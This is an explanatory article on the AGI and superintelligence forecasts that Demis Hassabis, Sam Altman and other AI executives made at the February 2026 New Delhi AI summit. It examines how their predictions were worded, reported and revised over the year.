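# What AI Company Leaders Said About AGI and Superintelligence at the 2026 New Delhi Summit

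## What was the New Delhi summit, and who made predictions there?

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) hosted by the Indian government in New Delhi in February 2026. Heads of state, researchers and company executives met at the Bharat Mandapam convention center, and several of the executives publicly predicted how soon AI would match or surpass people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated that artificial general intelligence was less than a decade away. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought early superintelligence might come sooner. Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI considered warnings of extreme risk a distraction.

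*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of cognitive work people can do, unlike older programs that could only do specific tasks such as playing chess or reading X-rays. This definition is loose enough that two researchers who agree about the technology can still predict different dates for AGI. One might count a system that does the work of a competent accountant, while another might require original discoveries in physics. *Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best people. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said in New Delhi that a superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive ("certainly me") and do better research than the best scientists.

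In AI, a *timeline* is a forecast of when a given level of capability will arrive, so a person with "short timelines" expects it soon. *Existential risk* is the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ends its control over its own future. Worry about that risk started the series of summits that includes New Delhi.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, follows the series from there. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China and India, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks and opportunities of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Governments and companies also agreed that states should test new models before release, and several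 governments set up AI safety institutes that could do the testing. Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Fewer countries signed this time, and China and India did not, but sixteen leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments.

The emphasis changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. Nearly sixty countries endorsed a statement that dealt mostly with sustainability, human rights and inclusion, but Britain and the United States did not. The British government complained that the text did not adequately address national security, while the American vice president, JD Vance, told the meeting that Europe's heavy regulation could hold back innovation. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

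By the New Delhi summit, the organizers had put "impact" in the title. They arranged the program under three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups, and steered discussion toward what AI could do for farming, health care, schools and public services, especially in poorer countries. India was the first host from the Global South. Singh and colleagues counted fifteen references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, fourteen in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's, where the corresponding passage is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". These counts are a crude measure of policy change, and one of the seven working groups still dealt with "Safe and Trusted AI". It proposed a shared store of testing tools called the "AI Safety Commons", which appears to be the same project as the "Trusted AI Commons" in the declaration.

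Still, the count matches what people said at the time. In a speech published on PMINDIA, the Indian prime minister's website, Narendra Modi divided the world into people who see fear in AI and people who see fortune in it, and placed India in the second group. Amlan Mohanty, who advises the Indian government on AI policy, said instead that the meaning of safety had widened to include good data on jobs and economic change as well as malicious use and national security. Jett and Perlo (2026) quote him in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, a report for NBC News.

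Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, was less pleased. He told Fortune that delegates had discussed loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but that none of it reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). In *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), the education company DeepLearning.AI instead welcomed the turn away from "unrealistic science-fiction worries". Nobody in these accounts points to a finding that the dangers discussed at Bletchley had shrunk, but the new hosts had different priorities. The boldest statements about the future of AI came from company heads, at a meeting whose official business was mostly about using existing AI.

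### Dates, attendance and declaration

The summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026, and the trade exhibition beside it stayed open until 21 February. Sources give different end dates for the summit because of the exhibition's extra day. The state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) gives 20 February, while Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 21 February. The government extended the exhibition on 18 February because of demand, according to News On AIR's *Govt extends India AI Impact Expo to Feb 21* (2026).

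Jett and Perlo report more than 250,000 registered attendees at the summit. Singh and colleagues report about 600,000 people attending in person, which may count some visitors once for each day they came. Exhibitors filled more than 70,000 square meters, according to *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau. Delegations came from over 100 countries, and at least twenty heads of state or government attended, including Emmanuel Macron of France and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil. Neither the United States nor China sent its head of state, and the summit overlapped with the Lunar New Year in China. Visitors complained of long lines and overcrowding.

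Most of the big AI developers sent senior people. The speakers included Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, and the heads of Indian groups such as Reliance and Tata. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia canceled at the last minute. OpenAI signed a deal with Tata, Anthropic announced one with the Indian software firm Infosys and opened an office in Bengaluru, and Google confirmed a $15 billion infrastructure investment. The Indian government said it expected more than $200 billion of AI and related investment over two years. Listeners could fairly consider these commercial interests when executives at the summit described how powerful their products were about to become, though a commercial motive does not make a forecast wrong.

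Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the Indian lab Sarvam AI, also signed two voluntary commitments, neither of which concerns AGI or extreme risk. They agreed to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to improve their testing in neglected languages and cultures.

The governments issued the non-binding New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact late on 21 February, after the conference had closed. In the full text, which the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary principles and platforms. The declaration does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence. The United States, China, Russia and Britain all endorsed it, probably in part because it obliges them to do so little.

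The number of endorsements rose from 88 countries and international organizations on 21 February to 91 three days later, when IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) named Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala as the newcomers. The embassy's list has 89 endorsers, made up of 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. It seems to date from between those two counts, since it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. By the end of April, Singh and colleagues put the total at 92, although their essays differ on whether that figure includes the two organizations.

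### The four speakers

Demis Hassabis is co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. When Modi had the technology leaders join hands for the cameras, Altman and Amodei held hands with their other neighbors but not with each other. Arthur Mensch is co-founder and chief executive of Mistral AI, a French company that releases many of its models as open-weight, so others can download and adapt the trained parameters.

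Hassabis spoke on two consecutive days, and his forecast differed slightly between them. IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) reports that he made the first remark on 18 February at "a session" of the summit. This was probably the research symposium that day, since Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a thin source, reports that he gave the symposium's opening keynote.

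Most of the other remarks were made on 19 February, when the organizers closed the exhibition to the public and admitted only invited guests. The Digital Watch Observatory, which follows digital policy, published transcripts of the keynotes by Altman, Amodei (*Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026)) and Hassabis (*Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026)), and a record of an afternoon session for political and business leaders (*Leaders’ Plenary*). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a roundup of the leaders' remarks, has the fullest quotations from Mensch's speech.

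| Date (February 2026) | Speaker | Occasion | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Hassabis | Summit session, probably the research symposium | IANS report |
| 19, 10:00–10:15 | Amodei | Keynote | Digital Watch transcript |
| 19, 12:45–13:00 | Altman | Keynote | Digital Watch transcript |
| 19, 13:30–13:45 | Hassabis | Keynote | Digital Watch transcript |
| 19, afternoon | Amodei and Hassabis, among others | Leaders' plenary | Digital Watch session record |
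| 19 | Mensch | Speech on stage | Quotations in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| 20 | Mensch | Interview | Press interview |

The times are the slots Digital Watch lists, and the speeches could be much shorter. Amodei's was 769 words, or a little over five minutes. None of the three keynotes was long enough for the speaker to set out the evidence behind a forecast.

### How reliable the transcripts are

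The Digital Watch transcripts are machine-made and contain obvious errors. Hassabis appears as "Sir Hesibus", Reliance Jio as "Reliance Geo", and Anthropic's Claude as "CLODS". A stray "Thank you very much" interrupts one of Amodei's sentences about the Global South, and a phrase about scientists repeats several times in a row near the end of Hassabis's speech. Readers can correct errors like these themselves.

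Mistakes in the transcript are more dangerous when they read fluently. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes Altman as saying "No AI lab, no AI system can deliver a good future on their own". In the same place, the transcript has three sentences, and the first two are about living in a world without worries over safety and building a system "where we can do that". Those two are grammatical but make little sense, and the software very likely produced them from a few misheard words. Elsewhere, the transcript has Altman saying "We're somewhat less concerned about the long-term future", between a thought about how people care for one another and one about jobs. That may be another transcription error, and because it would make a striking quotation, nobody should attribute it to Altman without a second source.

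News reports can be used to check the most important sentences in the transcript. ANI's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026), a news agency report time-stamped 13:28 on the day of the speech, gives Altman's forecast in the same words as the transcript, including the condition "If we are right" at the start of the claim about 2028. But press coverage has errors too. The MIT Sloan roundup omits that condition, which makes Altman sound much more certain.

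Summaries can also change a prediction. In the transcript of his keynote, Hassabis says AGI is "on the horizon, maybe within the next five years", and the MIT Sloan roundup quotes the same words. The summary that Digital Watch prints above the transcript turns this into a warning that AGI is "likely" to appear in that time. These forecasts are so hedged that replacing "maybe" with "likely" changes the prediction. Hassabis's earlier figure, from 18 February, is based on the IANS report, which quotes only the phrase "on the horizon in five to eight years".

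## What did Demis Hassabis predict, and what does he think is still missing?

Hassabis gave two different forecasts in New Delhi, one day apart. At a summit session on 18 February he said that AGI was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years". Panda (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts artificial general intelligence within 8 yrs*, has the full sentence. In his keynote on 19 February he said "maybe within the next five years", and he repeated the shorter figure in a LinkedIn post that week. (Panda puts the session on Tuesday the 17th, but IANS has Wednesday, and Hassabis spoke in Bengaluru on the Tuesday.)

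Hassabis's Wednesday forecast of five to eight years from February 2026 means early 2031 to early 2034, while his Thursday forecast of "within the next five years" means by early 2031. Taken literally, the two hardly overlap. Panda's article also says Hassabis suggested AGI "by the end of the decade", which does not follow from the words it quotes, because even five years from February 2026 is 2031, after the decade ends. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) is closer with "after 2030", but it calls AGI's arrival then "highly likely", when Hassabis had only said "maybe".

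Both figures appear to be reported correctly. The longer figure also appears in Outlook Business' *AI is a Huge Opportunity for India's Youth* (2026), an interview from around the time of the summit. Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation* (2026) quotes the shorter figure from the keynote, in the same words as the Digital Watch transcript.

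Hassabis did not explain the difference. He may have been speaking loosely, since both figures include five years and both come with a "maybe". The two figures could also be consistent. In January he had stood by a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Someone who believes that can truthfully say AGI may come within five years, while expecting a good part of the remaining 50% to fall between 2031 and 2034. The keynote figure is probably the better guide to his view, because it is closer to what he said both before and after the summit.

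### What he means by AGI

On 17 February, in a public discussion at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, Hassabis defined AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities that humans can" (IISc transcript, *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He said he had used this definition for 20 to 30 years. He chose it because the human brain is the only general intelligence we know of, and so the only proof that one is possible.

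This standard covers everything human brains have done, including the work of the greatest scientists, so a system that could replace a typical office worker would not qualify. But it does not require a machine to be better than people, so the Asia Business Daily's headline, that AGI "must surpass human intelligence", goes beyond what Hassabis said.

To make the definition concrete, he proposed what reporters now call the Einstein test. Developers would train an AI system only on material written by the end of 1911, then check whether it arrived at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. (The IISc transcript misprints the year as 1950.) Hassabis thought that today's systems clearly could not do this and that a system that could was "still a few years away". He proposed the test in the Bengaluru discussion, although the Asia Business Daily places it at the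 New Delhi summit.

*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes a different version. In it, the system is given only the science from before 1901 and has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. Hassabis may have used both versions on different occasions. The 1911 version appears in the February transcript and in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), an account of an October interview.

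The choice of year matters a lot because by the end of 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and a first calculation of how gravity bends light. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. A system trained on all this would have to take the last and hardest step, but Einstein himself would have done much of the preparation.

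The test is attractive because it asks for a real discovery whose correct answer we already know, and a system cannot pass by remembering that answer if developers keep later writing out of the training data. That would be difficult, because a single modern preface to an old book or one misdated article could reveal the theory. The people running the test also know the answer and might unintentionally steer the system toward gravity. No existing model can take the test, because all of them were trained on text about relativity. Developers would have to train a new one on text from before 1911, and there is far less of that than modern models normally learn from. If the new model failed, they could not easily tell whether it lacked intelligence or just data.

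Hassabis also did not say how many attempts the system would get. If it produced 10,000 theories of gravity and one was right, the judges would be picking it out with hindsight that Einstein did not have.

A deeper problem is that Hassabis defines AGI by its breadth, but the test requires only a single achievement in theoretical physics. A system could pass it and still be unable to plan a house move. Almost every human would fail it, even though Hassabis's argument starts from the generality of the human brain. The test works best as a check on scientific originality, one ability he thinks is missing, and should not be the only basis for deciding whether AGI has arrived.

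### The missing abilities

Hassabis named three gaps in current systems at the session on 18 February. *"Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans," says DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026), an ANI report in The Tribune, has the longest quotations.

One gap is *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning after training and release. Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, until the model performs well. The developer then stops adjusting them and releases the model, "kind of frozen", as Hassabis put it. The model can still use new information from a user while that information stays in its *context window*, the text it can take in at one time. But the parameters do not change, so without a separate store of notes, the next conversation starts from the same place as the last. Hassabis would like systems to learn from experience and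 adapt to each person and task.

A bigger context window is only a partial solution. In Bengaluru, Hassabis compared it to human working memory, which holds around seven digits, while Gemini, Google's main AI model, can hold a million tokens (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word). A million tokens covers only about 20 minutes of video. The system keeps everything, relevant or not, and searching through all of it takes a lot of computation. People remember selectively, and Hassabis suggested that one function of emotion may be to mark what is worth keeping. He thought AI systems might need a way to forget, compressing what they store, and said DeepMind was researching how a model could estimate, when storing a memory, how useful it would be later.

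Changing a model's parameters after release by training it on new material can damage skills it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that keeps learning also eventually differs from the one its developer tested for safety.

Hassabis also pointed to long-term planning, saying that current systems can plan over short periods but not over years as people do. A language model produces its output one token at a time, and an *agent*, a system that carries out tasks by itself, takes one action at a time. Each step builds on the earlier ones, so small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time, a hundred-step task about 37% of the time, and a thousand-step task almost never. Real agents do better than this because they can notice and repair some of their mistakes,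 but a model that seems reliable in a short exchange can still fail at a long project.

Hassabis thought inconsistency was probably one of the biggest gaps. He called today's systems "jagged intelligences", very good at some things and very poor at others, "including sometimes the same things". He gave the example of mathematics, where models can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and still get elementary problems wrong if someone asks in a certain way. A person who understands a method can usually apply it however the question is worded, but a model has learned from examples, and an unusual wording can take it away from the patterns it learned, even when the problem is easy.

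In Bengaluru, Hassabis had added "true creativity" to the list. He had explained what he meant in January, in a discussion with Dario Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos, when he said that coming up with a new question or hypothesis was much harder than solving an existing problem, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *The Day After AGI* (2026). He told the Bengaluru audience that scientific taste, the sense of which questions are worth asking, was probably the hardest thing for machines to imitate, and that they might acquire it only by doing their own experiments.

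Hassabis was describing the models of February 2026, and developers were already working on all of these gaps. The gaps also explain why he expected AGI later than some of his competitors did, because if AGI requires every human ability, it won't arrive until AI has the last of them.

### How he expects to get there

Hassabis told the summit that AGI would probably combine foundation models with reinforcement learning. A *foundation model*, such as Gemini, is trained on a huge amount of text, images and other data, and developers can adapt it to many uses. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a score for the results, and changes its behavior to score higher. According to Panda's report, Hassabis wants to use the foundation model "almost like a model of how the world works" and then do reinforcement learning and planning on top. The foundation model would predict the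 result of each possible action. A planner would use these predictions to compare many sequences of actions before the system acted in the real world, and reinforcement learning would strengthen the choices that turned out well.

DeepMind has combined learning and planning in this way before. In a conversation at Stanford (transcript in McDowell, 2026), Hassabis recalled the company's early attempts to make a program learn the video game Pong from only the 20,000 pixels on the screen. For months it could not win a point, but then it began to win points and soon whole games. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a learned sense of promising moves to narrow a search that was otherwise too large to complete. Hassabis hopes that foundation models can guide planning in the wider world in the same way.

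But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program's results can always be scored. Hassabis acknowledged a version of this problem in Davos. He said coding and mathematics were easier to automate partly because their output can be verified, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need a slow experiment. Reinforcement learning will therefore tend to work best where results are easy to check, which may be one cause of the jaggedness he complains about. The combination also helps more with planning than with continual learning, because developers normally finish the reinforcement learning before release as well.

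Hassabis is less skeptical of today's technology than some reports suggest. Fortune (2026) quotes him in Davos as saying that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, and groups him with Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks that large language models do not lead to human-level intelligence. But in an early 2026 interview on CMSWire, Hassabis rejected LeCun's view that these models are a dead end. For him, the only debate was whether they are "a key component or the only component" of AGI. So he leaves open the possibility that more work on existing methods could supply the missing abilities without a new invention.

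### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

In his keynote, Hassabis also said he expected AGI to have roughly ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, taking about ten years instead of a hundred. At Stanford, he multiplied the two numbers to get "a hundred X" and added that this was probably an underestimate.

The multiplication is correct for the pace of change, since ten times as much change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as fast. But Hassabis did not say what he was measuring. As a simplified example, if the Industrial Revolution doubled income per person in a century, income grew about 0.7% a year. Ten times the impact could mean ten times the gain, so income per person would grow elevenfold in a decade, or about 27% a year. It could also mean ten doublings, so income would double every year and be about a thousand times higher after a decade.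 Income would end up over 90 times as high in the second case as in the first, and both growth rates are far above the roughly 10% a year that the fastest-growing large economies have managed.

Hassabis gave no calculation to support either reading, and the phrase is best taken to mean "very big and very fast". At Stanford he was astonished that economists were still skeptical and were asking where AI was showing up in economic output. Their question is reasonable, because a technical breakthrough can take years to affect people's lives. Alphabet spun off Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis also runs, in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company is still planning its first human trial in October 2026.

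Hassabis told the BBC during the summit that governments have little time to prepare if the change comes within a decade. Bernama's *Google's AI boss calls for more research on threats posed by AI* (2026) summarizes the interview. He wanted more research on the threats from AI "to be done urgently" and "smart regulation" of "the real risks". The two risks he named were people using AI to do harm and humans losing control of systems as they become more capable. When the BBC asked whether he could slow down to give researchers more time, he replied that his company could contribute but was only one of many developers. He also admitted that regulators were struggling to keep up.

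He explained what he meant by "smart regulation" only later in the year. At Stanford he said that rules had to adapt quickly, because anything written two years earlier would already be long out of date. His July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, then proposed an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Developers would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

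In October he told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". The week before, he had warned at a conference in Dublin that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless safety standards improved. Kanchwala notes the tension between the two statements. They are compatible if he objects to fixed rules for a technology that nobody yet understands well, but a test that can keep a product off the market is still regulation in the ordinary sense.

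### How his forecast has moved

Hassabis talked about AGI long before the summit, though he didn't always give dates. In 2010, he and his co-founders pitched investors a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. As he recalled it at Stanford, the plan had no deadline. In May 2023, he expected "very capable, very general systems" within a few years, according to Fortune (2023). That is a much weaker claim than predicting AGI as he defines it, and it arguably came true with the chatbots of the following years.

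In 2025, Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, the first of his forecasts covered here to include a probability. When the moderator in Davos reminded him of it on 20 January 2026, he replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". A 50% chance is more informative than "maybe", although neither outcome could prove a single 50% forecast wrong. Digital Watch also notes an earlier range of five to ten years.

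After New Delhi, Hassabis predicted AGI somewhat sooner. In April, according to 澎湃新闻, he thought it very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In May he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he still broadly expected it around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. At Stanford he estimated 2030, plus or minus a year (the automatic transcript has "20, 30"). He spoke there in May, the week of Google's developer conference, though several reports date the conversation to June, when Stanford published it.

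In August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, handed daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, and became the company's chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In a note to staff, he described AGI as "close at hand" (9to5Google, 2026, *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*). By October, he said in the Wall Street Journal interview that he expected it in two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer."

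| When he said it | Forecast for AGI | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, and again in January 2026 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | By the end of 2030 at the latest |
| 18 February 2026 | Maybe in five to eight years | Early 2031 to early 2034 |
| 19 February 2026 | Maybe within five years | By early 2031 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
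| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Between the midpoints of the ranges he gave on 18 February and in October, his forecast for AGI moved more than three years closer, but it moved only about one year closer from his May estimate. Some of the fall from "five years" to "two to three" reflects only the passage of time, because 2030 is almost a year closer in December than in January. The October reports say he had previously been predicting three to five years, which fits his remarks in May but neither of the figures from New Delhi.

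He seems to have shortened his forecast without changing his definition of AGI. Kanchwala's account of the October interview gives the same definition and Einstein test as in February, and InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that he still thought AGI would differ from current models in its consistency and original ideas. But he had become more confident in the technology. In May he told Axios that the industry seemed to have found the right technical path, and at Stanford he said that agents had become really useful and that several things had arrived sooner than he expected.

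His choice of words calls for some caution. At Stanford he complained that some of his peers were "way too certain", and suspected that people might see motives such as fundraising behind their claims. The same month, he told Axios that he had himself picked "a little bit provocative" terms, such as "the foothills of the singularity", to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. That does not mean he invented the dates, but they did shift. Five months after he gave 2030, plus or minus a year, the early end of his range was late 2028, earlier than anything he had allowed for in May.

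## What did Sam Altman predict, and how firmly?

Altman's forecast was about superintelligence rather than AGI. He said OpenAI believed that "on our current trajectory" it "may be only a couple of years away" from building early versions of "true superintelligence". If OpenAI was right, he said, "more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside" in data centers than outside them by the end of 2028. In the Digital Watch transcript, he then calls this an extraordinary statement and adds "of course we could be wrong", but says it deserves serious consideration.

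### What the wording commits him to

Altman's forecast was conditional. It began "On our current trajectory", which assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its pace of early 2026. If developers ran short of chips or electricity, or decided to slow down, superintelligence could arrive years later than he predicted without making him wrong. Seven months after making the forecast, Altman himself supported a slowdown.

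Altman said only that early superintelligence "may" be a couple of years away, around early 2028, if the pace holds. He gave no probability, and someone could honestly say this whether they thought the chance was one in five or four in five.

The claim about data centers is even more tentative, because it has its own "could" and also depends on the forecast of superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that early superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving on time, and that if it does, data centers have a 50% chance of overtaking humanity in intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. The chance of both is then 25%. Data centers might also overtake humanity without superintelligence, by running huge numbers of less capable systems, so the total chance could be higher. Altman did not define "intellectual capacity", and whether data centers overtake humanity depends heavily on the measure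 used.

Altman said superintelligence would outdo the best executives and the best scientists, but only "at some point on its development curve", so a system could count as superintelligence before it could do either. The word "true" suggests a high standard, but "early versions" suggests a lower one. Altman did not say whether an early version could be a system that outdoes every mathematician but could not run a shop, or one that makes important discoveries only when experts keep correcting it.

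If OpenAI announced an early superintelligence in 2028, nobody could use Altman's keynote to decide whether it was one. Nor would his forecast be wrong if nothing arrived, because he only said "may". Still, the head of a leading AI company considered superintelligence within a few years likely enough to raise it with governments. He also had reasons to talk up the technology. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026) mentions that OpenAI was raising money and considering a stock market listing.

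### How the hedges disappeared

That article's headline omits "may" and "early versions". Its text includes "could" and "early forms", but both the article and the same outlet's roundup quote the claim about 2028 without the condition "If we are right". NewsDrum's wire report, *Democratisation of AI only fair and safe path forward* (2026), includes "could" but omits the condition and Altman's admission that he might be wrong. Outlook Business also omits the condition but includes the admission.

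Other outlets changed what he had predicted. In *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028*, Deepali (2026) attached the year 2028 to superintelligence, although Altman had used it only for the data centers. The dates are close, but "a couple of years" is looser than "by 2028", which sounds like a deadline. The Indian technology site CIOL advertised a "2-year AGI timeline", but its article described a two-year projection for early superintelligence.

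The largest change was in Fortune. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) states in its headline that AI "will soon" do the job better than Altman. Altman had said that a superintelligence would be capable of this at some point in its development, which could be long after the first version. All these changes made the forecast sound more certain or more immediate than it was.

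### The evidence he gave

Altman supported the forecast by pointing to AI's progress since his last visit to India, a little over a year earlier. In that time, he said, AI had gone from struggling with high school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics and deriving "novel results in theoretical physics".

The physics result was almost certainly one that OpenAI had announced six days before the keynote. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), by Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca and three co-authors, one of them from OpenAI, is about gluons, the particles that carry the force binding quarks together. Physicists work out how likely a given collision is from a quantity called an amplitude. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations relative to its motion, and a standard argument held that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon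 has the negative orientation. The paper finds that this argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way.

The physicists found the question and the flaw in the standard argument, and calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, which gave long, complicated formulas. GPT-5.2 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest public model, simplified these formulas, found a pattern and proposed a compact formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model worked for about twelve hours and produced a proof, which the physicists checked by other methods. The general formula and its proof came from the models, so Altman was entitled to speak of a novel result, though it relied on a lot of human preparation.

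For the mathematics, he probably had First Proof in mind, a set of ten questions that a group of mathematicians published early in February. The questions came from their own research, and they kept their solutions encrypted for about a week. In an interview the day after the keynote, Altman said that OpenAI's model had solved seven of ten unsolved problems, according to vibecodehq's blog post *Sam Altman*. This overstated the result. The mathematicians had already solved the problems, and OpenAI's own statement that day counted five proofs as probably correct, after the company had withdrawn a sixth. OpenAI's staff had also helped by choosing among several attempts and asking the model to expand some proofs after experts commented on them. Even so, five correct answers to research questions would have been far beyond any model of two years earlier.

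Altman understated what the best models could already do at the time of his previous visit to India, though. In September 2024, five months before that visit, OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for high school students. GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time, solved only 12%. The systems most people knew did struggle with school mathematics, but comparing them with the best current models makes progress look faster than it was.

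Altman's mathematical examples support the part of his description about research much better than the part about running a company. Hassabis had pointed out in Davos that mathematics is easier to automate because people can check the answers. But a chief executive may wait years to learn whether an acquisition was a good idea, and never find out what would have happened without it. AI systems solved far harder mathematical problems later in 2026, which further strengthens the part about research.

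### What else he said that week

Altman hedged with "may" in the keynote but was less careful elsewhere. On 14 February, at a student programming event in California, he said that AGI was likely within a few years and that anyone then a sophomore "will graduate into a world with AGI in it", according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). American sophomores are in the second of four years, so this means AGI by about the middle of 2028.

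On 20 February, Altman gave an interview in India at Express Adda, an event run by the Indian Express newspaper. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reports that he called AGI "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off". He also said that the takeoff, the period of rapid improvement around human-level AI, would be faster than he had originally thought because OpenAI's internal technology was already speeding up the company's research. He found this "stressful and anxiety-inducing", and suggested that OpenAI had models beyond the ones it had released.

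If AI helps to build the next generation of AI, progress could accelerate, and a forecast based on the past pace would be too cautious. This reason, which was not in the keynote, is a better one than the mathematics. But outsiders in February could not check how much OpenAI's internal models helped.

Altman also clarified in the interview that he had meant superintelligence, not AGI, was a few years away, according to stellar-moments.pages.dev, a minor site that summarizes the conversation. He thought AGI was already close because AI could do new research, build complex software and act as a doctor or lawyer, and that people had got used to these abilities. These examples would not meet Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires every human cognitive ability.

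Altman's own use of the term also shifts. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". In the passage reprinted in techyes.pages.dev's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026), he said literal AGI would need many more medium-sized breakthroughs. So when he says AGI is close, it is hard to know how much work he thinks is left.

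### His earlier forecasts

In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. The "couple of years" he gave in New Delhi would end in early 2028. Within a year and a half, he had brought the possible arrival of superintelligence forward by at least two years, although the New Delhi forecast was only for "early versions".

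Altman's 2025 essays were mostly about how near AGI was. In *Reflections*, published in January, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood and was turning its attention to superintelligence. Two weeks later he had to calm rumors that OpenAI had already achieved AGI in secret. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) describes him trying to shut down the online "hype".

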